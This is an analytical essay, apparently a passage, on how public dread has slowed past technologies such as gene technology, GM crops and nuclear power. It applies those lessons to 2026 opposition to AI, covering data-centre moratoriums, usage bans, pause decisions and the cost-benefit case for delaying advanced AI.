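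A single gatekeeper does not always slow a technology either. The FDA had as much power to stop insulin as the Hesse court had, but approved it in five months. Companies can also act as gatekeepers, as supermarkets did when they refused irradiated beef. Chinese farmers grew GM tobacco from 1992 but gave it up a few years later because foreign buyers, especially American cigarette makers, worried that smokers would reject it. Where several authorities can each grant approval, a company can look for a more favorable one. Boehringer Mannheim, a drug company that activists had largely left alone, got approval to expand its plant in conservative Bavaria within months, while Hoechst waited four years or more in Hesse. Boehringer's better reputation may have helped as much as the location.

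Early approval seemed to protect GM crops in Bolivia and Colombia, while Peru's slower procedure gave opponents time to organise. American insulin fits this pattern less well, because opponents had organised by 1976, six years before the FDA's decision, but by then the NIH had rules under which work could go ahead. Germany had only voluntary guidelines, and the Hesse court cited the lack of a law as a reason to stop construction. The lack of biosafety laws also helped opponents in several African countries. Clear rules may therefore matter more than early approval.

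When developers can move elsewhere, users lose less than the place they leave. Hoechst invested in France, and American stem cell scientists found private and state money. IVF grew without federal funding because patients paid for it. Kenyan farmers can't move their fields to a country that permits Bt maize, which is one reason the crop bans did more lasting damage.

Recombinant DNA and IVF, the two quick successes, had no accident to trigger a backlash. Recombinant DNA caused no outbreak, and Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was healthy. If she had been born with a serious defect, even one unrelated to IVF, opinion might have turned. Accidents that don't involve the feared technology can also harm it, as Chernobyl hurt gene technology in Germany and BSE hurt GM food. But a technology can stall without an accident. American reactor orders collapsed before Three Mile Island.

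### Livelihoods, identities and useful resistance

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), the Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma examined disputes over coffee, printing, margarine, tractors, recorded music and GM crops, among others. He argued that people resist new technology mainly because they expect to lose something, such as income, status or a way of life, and that they often express this as a concern about safety or morals. For example, American dairy farmers attacked margarine, which competed with butter, as unwholesome and won taxes and restrictions on it.

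Something similar happened inside the German drug companies. Gene technology favoured biologists over the organic chemists who had built the industry, and Weber and colleagues found that some chemists used the public's moral objections to argue against it. Managers of chemical divisions did the same when competing with drug divisions for money. Juma's account fits the protests outside the companies less well. Workers' representatives feared that the protesters would cost them jobs, so concern for livelihoods was a reason to support the plant. The churches, feminists and environmentalists who opposed gene technology had no income at stake and were defending beliefs, including a view of nature and a determination never to repeat Nazi eugenics. *Splicing genes, splitting society* (Gill, 1995) also identifies these beliefs as roots of the German opposition. Juma's point about identity explains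 their opposition better than his point about income.

The social psychologist Martin Bauer, who edited *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), argues that resistance can improve a technology. He compares it to pain, which draws attention to a problem and prompts a change in behaviour. The Asilomar scientists are a good example, since their worries led to the use of weakened bacteria and graded safety levels, which let the research continue.

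German objectors also found real faults. Hensel, Garbe and Rust (1990), three Green members of parliament, described applications for gene technology facilities by BASF, Grünenthal and Hoechst's subsidiary Behring. In all three cases, they wrote, objectors persuaded officials that the applications contained too little information to judge the risks, and the companies had to supply more. They also quoted Hesse officials who admitted in 1987 that they lacked the expertise to supervise such work. The Greens were parties to the dispute, but the officials had no obvious reason to overstate their lack of expertise.

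The safety improvement at Hoechst was small for the time it took. Local officials required a higher safety level than the national expert commission thought necessary, but the company could have met that requirement without years of blocked permits and a court order. At Asilomar, scientists agreed on specific precautions within seven months of the pause. The dispute in Hesse was over whether to allow the Hoechst plant at all, so no extra precaution could have ended it.

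## What public opposition to AI has slowed so far

Organised opposition to advanced AI is much newer than opposition to GM crops or nuclear power, so most of its effects are still hard to measure. Worry about AI is widespread in surveys, yet more than a billion people use it. The public has clearly obstructed only one part of the industry, the construction of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

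### Worry and use have grown together

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared this with four other American surveys from 2026 that used random samples. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI.

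The size of the gap depends on how the question is worded. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34 percent expected more good. In an Ipsos survey in October, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good". Worry has also grown since Pew first asked its question in 2021. Concerned people then outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, though the question described AI slightly differently. They now outnumber them by more than five to one.

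Quinnipiac came closest to measuring dread in September, when it asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73 percent believe there is such a risk. That may be too strong, because people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, and many might not have mentioned this danger unprompted.

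In a Pew survey of 37 countries, people were both concerned and excited about AI in general but pessimistic about its effects on work and inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). In the United States, concern is rising among young adults (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

People who worry about AI do not necessarily want to stop it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. But most were open to AI doing administrative and some medical work if a person checked it.

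Worry hasn't kept people from using AI either. Quinnipiac reported in March that Americans were using it more while their opinion of it got worse. Chatbots reach users directly, so retailers can't block them as supermarkets did irradiated beef. But data centres need land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and local officials can often refuse at least one.

### Votes and moratoriums on data centres

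Voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centres in all but one. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives the results.

- Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centres outright. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, which rules out large AI sites, since these often need hundreds.
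- All seven votes in Illinois went against data centres, though some were only advisory.
- In Wisconsin, one community now requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million.
- The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

These towns are not a random sample, because a question is more likely to reach the ballot where people already care about it. But opposition extends beyond them. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. The effect on national politics is less clear. Ohio's new senator, Sherrod Brown, campaigned against data centres and won, but Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the issue probably did not change many votes.

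States have begun to act too. In July New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium, which stops state permits for new data centres above 50 megawatts for up to a year while officials write rules. The moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). However, the state had not attracted the largest sites, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a similar measure earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

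A local vote does not always stop a project. Fortune (2026) reported in May that residents of Saline, Michigan, had voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later.

### Why people object

Most of the stated objections are practical. Trapnell lists water and electricity use, noise from cooling systems and generators, land use and pressure on local grids. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the moratorium, she cited utility bills and natural resources. The state is also studying air quality and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a resident who complained that utility customers, not the developer, end up paying for new infrastructure.

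Little of this opposition is dread, as defined for the earlier technologies. People who fear a higher electricity bill are worried about an ordinary cost that regulators can measure, though people may overestimate it. Fear of AI itself probably adds to the opposition. In October people protested against both AI and data centres outside New York's City Hall, and opposing a data centre is one of the few ways that people who fear for their jobs or for humanity can vote on AI. Researchers could estimate how much this fear adds by comparing opposition to a data centre with opposition to a factory that needs the same land, water and power.

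Companies' concessions will provide another test of why people oppose data centers. New York's plan would make developers contribute to grid upgrades, and Meta has agreed to pay for a power plant to supply one of its sites. If electricity bills are the main objection, such deals should calm many opponents, but they won't satisfy people who object to AI itself.

### How many projects opposition has stopped

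Two groups that track these disputes publish the most detailed counts. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its figures for early 2026 are in *Q1 2026*, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports those for the second quarter. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, counts only cancellations that followed local opposition. Its 2026 total is in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports its count for 2025.

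| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | Cancelled | 2025 | 25 | Under $130 billion |
| Heatmap | Cancelled | January–September 2026 | – | At least $260 billion |

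Both trackers show far more disruption in 2026 than in 2025, but they differ on the trend within the year. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half in the quarter after the surge of early 2026, which it had called a structural shift. Heatmap found that cancellations were speeding up, and about $130 billion of its total came in July to September.

Other counts for those three months are lower. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae found 16 projects stopped by community opposition, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the quarter at $64 billion, half of Heatmap's figure. Heatmap thinks its own number is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

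These totals include some projects that would have failed anyway, so they don't measure how much opposition caused. Heatmap found that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local resistance in 2026. Estimating how many of those cancellations the resistance caused would require the failure rate of similar unopposed projects. If that rate were 30 percent, for example, opposition would explain 20 of the 50 percentage points, or about $100 billion of the $260 billion.

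### Whether cancelled projects mean less computing power

The main argument that opposition has made little difference comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre construction. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, June 2026) reported that over six months the firm had changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent for sites that the biggest technology companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for sites that other developers rent out.

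Some argue that most cancelled projects existed only on paper. Anyone can announce a data centre, but building one requires land, a power supply, permits and equipment ordered long in advance. By April, companies in Texas had asked for grid connections totalling more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand, and most of those requests will never lead to a building. Where opposition does threaten a serious project, the developer often withdraws before the vote and moves to a friendlier county. Moving delays the project and adds expense, but the withdrawal does not mean one fewer data centre overall.

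This is good evidence about 2026 but weaker evidence about later years. The firm says a data centre can take more than four years to build after the developer buys the land, and it expects early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later, so cancelling them could hardly have changed a forecast for 2026. The firm also played down moratoriums, saying they covered places where almost nobody was building. New York has since adopted one, and Heatmap mentions a state-level moratorium in Texas, where developers want to build a great deal.

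The usual effect of opposition on a serious project is delay. The clearest example is a campus for the software company Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle told investors in June that customers would get the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it in 2029 and give several reasons for the later date.

1. The developers planned two gas-fired power plants on the site and asked for emission limits just below the level at which stricter federal rules apply. State officials found that the plants could emit far more than that.
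2. After about 7,155 public comments, and with the developers about to change their plans, the state put off its decision by three months and ordered a public hearing.
3. In April Oracle gave up the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas.
4. The state's land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal energy regulator began a full review of the route.

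Organised opponents slowed each step, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but the missing pipeline pushed the date to 2029. Opposition alone probably accounts for only months of the two-year delay.

Shortages delay many more data centers. The wait for a grid connection has reached 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Major makers of transformers and other electrical equipment are booked up for three or four years, and one transformer part takes three to five years to arrive. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, while the research firm Sightline Climate knew of only nine cancellations. *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* (Innis, 2026) reports that project delays caused construction in North America's major markets to fall for the first time since 2020, even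 though almost no space was vacant.

These shortages also limit the harm a cancellation does. If there are too few transformers for all the planned sites, cancelling one site lets another take its place in the queue, and the total built stays about the same. Opposition reduces the total only when sites with permits and power become scarcer than the equipment.

Industrial Info Resources, a market research company, counts 2,441 American data centres planned to start construction between January 2026 and December 2028, worth $2.48 trillion. The $260 billion of cancelled projects counted by Heatmap is about a tenth of that. Since some of those projects would have failed anyway and others will move, the loss so far is probably a few percent of planned construction. Comparing the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies are spending this year makes the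 effect look bigger, because a project's total covers several years of spending. If cancellations continued at the pace of July to September until the end of 2028, however, they would reach about $1.4 trillion, and developers would find it much harder to move projects elsewhere.

Public opposition has measurably slowed individual data centre projects, but only part of that opposition came from dread. The computing power available for AI has not clearly fallen yet. The net loss from the slowdown is unknown. It would include delayed jobs, tax revenue and computing power, minus any higher bills, water use and pollution that the towns avoided.

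### Limits on using AI

Restrictions on the use of AI are narrower. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers all students. The bans reduce AI use in the classroom, but children can still use it at home.

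Any delay in bringing AI into schools may have done students little harm. A Stanford review, described by Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Pupils commonly and visibly let chatbots do their homework, so worry about this is hard to call dread.

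Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). These apps harm identifiable victims, and many people would object to them on moral grounds even if the pictures never spread. The ban removes one use of AI but barely affects the development of general-purpose models. The amendment that introduced it also postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, temporarily loosening the EU's AI rules overall.

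American states have also restricted particular uses of AI. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI, but let licensed therapists use AI for administrative work. Like the school bans, the law limits people's access to AI. It could harm people who can't find or afford a human therapist, or protect them from bad advice, depending on how well the AI would have treated them.

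### Slowdowns that came from the government and a company

Two other slowdowns in 2026 affected the most advanced models, but neither is good evidence that public dread can slow AI. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October.

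The order clearly caused a delay, because users lost access to the models for 19 days, but its link to public opinion is much less clear. Officials acted through a national security power, without a public vote or a court case. According to a November report in The Information, the administration has refused to release information about its system for testing models, so outsiders can't rule out that public worry made officials more willing to act. The harm was probably small, since the interruption was short and users could turn to other companies' models.

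On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is worried about what its own future models might do. Public pressure may have made the delay easier to choose, but nobody outside the company had the power to impose it.

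The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors have not agreed to wait.

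## How far the earlier cases apply to advanced AI

People who follow AI disagree about where the present opposition will lead. Some fear a decades-long ban, like Europe's refusal to plant GM crops. Others think competition between companies and countries will overwhelm any backlash. Still others expect opposition to stop certain uses and building sites but leave most of the technology alone. The earlier cases include a precedent for each of these outcomes.

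### A long block, a weak backlash or an uneven one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI. In a November 2023 interview with UnHerd, he worried that AI could become so stigmatised that nobody dared say anything good about it, ending in a "permafrost" in which nobody ever builds the most advanced systems. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than it had seemed a year earlier. He still wanted people to be slightly more worried than they were.

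*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) explains how such a block could arise without anyone intending it. When a short pause comes up for review, the people in charge are neither very old nor very sick, so they lose little by waiting a bit longer for a technology that might cure diseases. Their healthy successors reason the same way at the next review. The GM cases offer some support, since Kenya's and Peru's temporary bans both outlasted their original terms. But Bostrom expects rivalry to prevent endless postponement of AI, unless a single country or an international body controls the timing.

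That rivalry is the main reason to expect a backlash too weak to matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build human-level AI as a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms everyone equally. In an invented example, winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and either competitor's system has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 500. The expected damage is 50, so building first is worth 50 and letting the rival build first is worth −50. If the disaster were twice as bad, those values would fall to 0 and −100. Building first would still be better by 100, so both sides would keep racing.

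In this model, a "warning shot", meaning a limited AI disaster, does not slow the race by itself. It can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own system more than its rival's. To slow the race, the disaster would have to be bad enough to change what competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by making developers liable for damage.

The result holds only if somebody always builds the system. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a case in which both sides can stop. In its model, a country that holds back alone is exposed to its rival's progress, but both gain if both hold back, because the risk and expense fall while their relative positions stay the same. An agreement to hold back lasts only as long as each country could still respond in time to a secret advance by the other. The history of reaching such agreements is not encouraging. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance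 Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

Public worry alone has not led any government to pause AI development either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that countries could still adopt a moratorium out of self-interest, cites 2023 polling in which about 60 percent supported a six-month pause.

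So far, the response to AI most resembles the uneven backlash. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, list temporary halts to data centre construction in places as different as San Francisco, Hamilton in Ontario, and Thailand. They also describe protest posters against killer robots, surveillance cameras and chatbots' water use, among other things. A movement with so many targets seems more likely to win many small restrictions than one large ban. Europe's treatment of GM crops is similarly uneven, since it imports them as animal feed but hardly grows any.

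### What protest achieved in earlier cases

Two 2023 studies examined historical evidence on whether protest could slow AI. Their author disclosed having joined AI protests. For the study of GM crops, the author spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature, surveyed six historians, and asked whether similar protests could bring about an AI pause led by the United States alone within about five years.

The movement against GM crops was small. The researcher found no protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Activists combined publicity stunts with pressure on supermarkets and raids on test plots, which added £180,000 to the security costs of one British wheat trial. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the moratorium must explain part of that drop. Opponents also had allies in office, including Green parties in governing coalitions. The researcher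 found no governing party that wanted to pause AI, and concluded that this outweighed the signs favouring a pause, such as widespread public worry.

The study advised protesters to talk about injustice, such as a few executives deciding for everybody, instead of quoting probabilities of extinction. It suggested an alliance with artists whose work companies use to train models. It also recommended that protesters consider disrupting prominent AI events, but not sabotaging the supply of computer chips, because sabotage would alienate supporters and invite a crackdown. Some of its reasoning is now out of date. It judged that AI companies did not yet lobby more than the biotechnology industry had, but AI companies are much richer now. Politicians have also begun to campaign against data centres, though this falls far short of promising to stop the training of new models.

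For the other study, a researcher spent two to five hours on each of six cases: experiments on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, GM crops, and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The researcher chose technologies with powerful backers and with opponents who feared something like a catastrophe, then estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of each restriction.

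| Restriction | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard sunlight experiment planned in Sweden | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to GM approvals | 30–50 |
| Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| American bans on CFCs in the 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |

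If Europe's GM moratorium had a 40 percent chance without protest, for example, the estimate implies a 70 to 90 percent chance with it. These are one person's judgements after a few hours of reading, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. The German figure is probably low because it counts only the effect of protest, and Fukushima would have alarmed voters even without protests. All six cases ended in some restriction, so they can show that protest sometimes works but not how often.

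One critic objected that GM crops and nuclear power are misleading precedents for AI, because no company in those disputes could spend what AI companies can, and governments did not consider the technologies as important for competing with other countries. The researcher replied that Swedish politicians had thought nuclear weapons vital to national security and still gave them up. The critic's other argument, that politicians who only want to calm an alarmed public may restrict the wrong things, is harder to answer. The critic therefore preferred the example of CFCs, where scientists identified the danger and the public mobilised behind them.

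The GM record supports the critic on this. European governments voted much the same way whatever the crop or trait, so their votes did little to separate risky crops from harmless ones. A similar backlash against AI could keep useful software out of hospitals without restricting the training of dangerous models, because people encounter only the software. New York's moratorium on data centres already applies according to megawatts, whatever the computers are used for.

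### AI on each of the six conditions

The conditions that seemed to determine whether fear delayed a technology differ between parts of AI, so the table treats three parts separately.

| | Using AI tools | Building data centres | Training more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the people at risk see a benefit? | Usually | Neighbours see little | Not yet |
| Is there an easy substitute? | Often | Other sites | Existing models |
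| Can one body refuse? | In schools and licensed professions | Yes, local or state officials | Yes, governments that control the chips |
| Did it spread before opposition organised? | Yes | No, for new sites | Partly |
| Can the work move? | Yes, online | Yes, at a cost | To few places |
| Has there been a triggering accident? | No | No | No |

Chatbots resemble genetically engineered insulin more than GM soybeans, because the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. That benefit protects existing tools from public opposition much better than future ones. Voters might accept a ban on training larger models more easily than a ban on tools they use at work, because a training ban would not take away anything they already use.

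Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a regime that would limit the computing power used for training but allow free use of existing models. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. People would feel they gave up little by refusing a new model because they could still use the older ones, just as they could still buy ordinary food when they refused GM food. Barnett also expects restraint to become harder as society grows more dependent on AI.

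**Gatekeepers.** A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and most of the computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Governments could therefore stop people from training models much more easily than from using them. Once a developer releases a model, anyone can copy it, since even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy, downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose by 400 percent there.

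*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a similar contrast between self-driving cars and deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people). Self-driving cars are run by identifiable companies that answer to regulators, and one of them, Uber, suspended testing after a fatal crash in 2018. Reports of deepfake incidents rose after new image and video generators came out, and the industry showed no comparable restraint. Public fear can stop a robotaxi company, but it has little influence over thousands of anonymous users. The before-and-after changes for the cars were not statistically significant, so the evidence for the contrast comes more from the deepfakes.

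**Timing.** AI tools spread widely before much organised opposition existed, which should protect them as early approval protected Bolivia's GM soybeans. Control over training may weaken, however, as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, something that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years. At the fast rate, it would take about three in two years. These projections assume that the trend holds and applies equally to small training runs, which may not be true, but they suggest that governments cannot count on having the same control over training in 2031.

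AI developers who lose a site can usually find another, and a company can serve a country over the internet from outside it. Training is harder to move because few places have enough chips. When American stem cell research moved abroad, the move preserved much of its benefit to science. Moving dangerous AI research abroad does not remove the danger, since a harmful system could affect people anywhere. Bostrom's list of the possible results of a badly designed pause includes secret programmes, less careful developers and a shift to military work.

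AI has had no accident comparable to Chernobyl, but BSE and the cloned sheep Dolly helped turn Europeans against GM food even though neither involved it. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that product launches and chief executives' presentations can also focus public concern. An accident sets a technology back most where opponents are already organised, as they were in Germany before Fukushima. The best-organised opponents of AI today are fighting data centres, so an AI accident might first halt the construction of data centres, even if they had nothing to do with the accident.

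These conditions suggest that a backlash would affect some parts of AI more than others. Everyday tools look well protected, while data centres look exposed. Training is the hardest to predict, because a government could stop it and the public would hardly notice the loss, but no government wants to stop alone.

### When the warnings come from experts

The comparison with GM food fails on the question of danger. Scientific reviews found no special risk in eating approved GM crops, so the fear of poisoning was mistaken. But many of the people who know AI best are among the most worried about it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay from Barnett's institute, points out that the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside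 pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10 percent, and on another occasion put the existential risk above 50 percent.

Recombinant DNA is a better match for AI, since scientists raised that alarm themselves. The accidents they feared did not happen, so expert alarm can be sincere and still excessive. But the biologists were few enough to stop together, and they could test their precautions at small scale before doing riskier experiments.

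Some researchers reject the warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent agents. Luccioni and LaCroix go further and call the alarm a moral panic that the AI companies stir up. They argue that a company warning that its product could end civilisation is also advertising the product's power, and that the warning distracts people from present harms such as strained power grids and water supplies.

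Commercial motives could explain some of the chief executives' warnings, but they explain much less of what academics such as Bengio say, and a warning that helps a company commercially can still be true. Hinton's two figures are a better reason for doubt. They differ fivefold because they are judgements about something that has never happened, whereas deaths from reactors and coal plants can be counted. We therefore cannot say whether public fear of AI exceeds the real risk, or by how much. The experts' warnings also do not justify every objection. A town that refuses a data centre over noise does nothing to prevent a catastrophe if the developer builds it in the next county.

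### When a delay is worth its cost

If a fear may be partly justified, a delay can be worth more than it costs. A delay pays if

Δp × L > B

where Δp is the drop in the probability of disaster that the delay brings about, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and B is the benefits that the delay postpones. Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even drop, B/L.

| Size of the loss compared with the postponed benefits | Break-even drop in probability |
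|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 percentage points |
| 100 times | 1 percentage point |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 percentage points |

For GM food, the danger of poisoning that a delay could remove was close to zero, so it could not have justified decades of waiting. For AI, death rates give some support to the ratio of 100 between the harm of a disaster and the harm of a year's delay. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, and that the disaster would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. The disaster is then about 130 times as bad as a year's delay, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the break-even cut in risk is less than a tenth of a point. Counting higher incomes and better health raises the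 break-even cut, and counting future generations lowers it, perhaps enormously.

Under this rule, the case for delay depends on how much waiting would lower the risk of catastrophe, whatever its starting level. People often focus on the starting level instead, as Bengio did when he told Fortune (2025) that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. If a year's work cut the risk from 1 percent to half a percent, the delay would not be justified if a catastrophe were 100 times as harmful as waiting a year, but it would easily be justified if a catastrophe were 1,000 times as harmful.

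Bostrom's best-known figure concerns yet another question, whether to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) now or never. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if AI ended ageing. Building it raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so it would raise the average even at a 97 percent risk. If success added only 20 years, the limit on x would be about 33 percent. Because the test uses an average, a gamble that killed 97 people in every 100 and gave the other three 1,400 years each would also pass. The calculation also gives no weight to people not yet born. Bostrom notes that in earlier work, which did count them, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

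His models of delay are more useful for judging a pause. In them, the best choice is usually to wait between a few months and a few years, and to do so late, once researchers have a system they can test. Long waits make sense mainly when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. If the research moves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it makes no progress, waiting usually achieves little. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

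Waiting also has value because a government that holds back can still stop if bad news arrives. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes this in a model where people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. With hindsight, it judges the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught researchers a great deal. What researchers learned is a stronger reason than the lack of harm, because a precaution against an unlikely disaster usually looks unnecessary afterwards.

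A pause can also make Δp negative. Bostrom warns that if chips and methods keep improving during a pause, developers may make a sudden leap when it ends, which could be more dangerous than steady progress. A pause by only some developers has less effect on both sides of the rule, because users can still benefit from other companies' models and those companies still pose a risk.

### What each expectation predicts

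The three expectations lead to different predictions for the years to 2030.

| | Long block | Weak backlash | Uneven backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Countries stop building, and total computing power levels off | Cancelled projects reopen elsewhere, and forecasts hold | Total keeps growing, but costs rise and sites shift to friendlier places |
| Training | A temporary pause in a leading country becomes open-ended | Pauses last weeks and competitors ignore them | Short pauses or tests before release, different in each country |
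| Use | Popular tools disappear or need licences | Restrictions lapse or people evade them | Schools, medicine and some countries keep limits, and most other uses continue |
| After a serious accident | Bans spread to unrelated uses | Tougher language and little change | Strict rules for the use or site involved |

New York's moratorium will provide an early test. An extension in 2027 would fit the long block or the uneven backlash, and a quiet expiry would fit the weak backlash. Computing power in 2028 and 2029 is a better test, because the early-stage projects that opponents are cancelling now would have opened about then. If North American capacity falls well short of forecasts while other regions make up the difference, opposition has shifted the industry to those regions. The long block would require a worldwide shortfall that shortages of transformers and grid connections could not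 explain.
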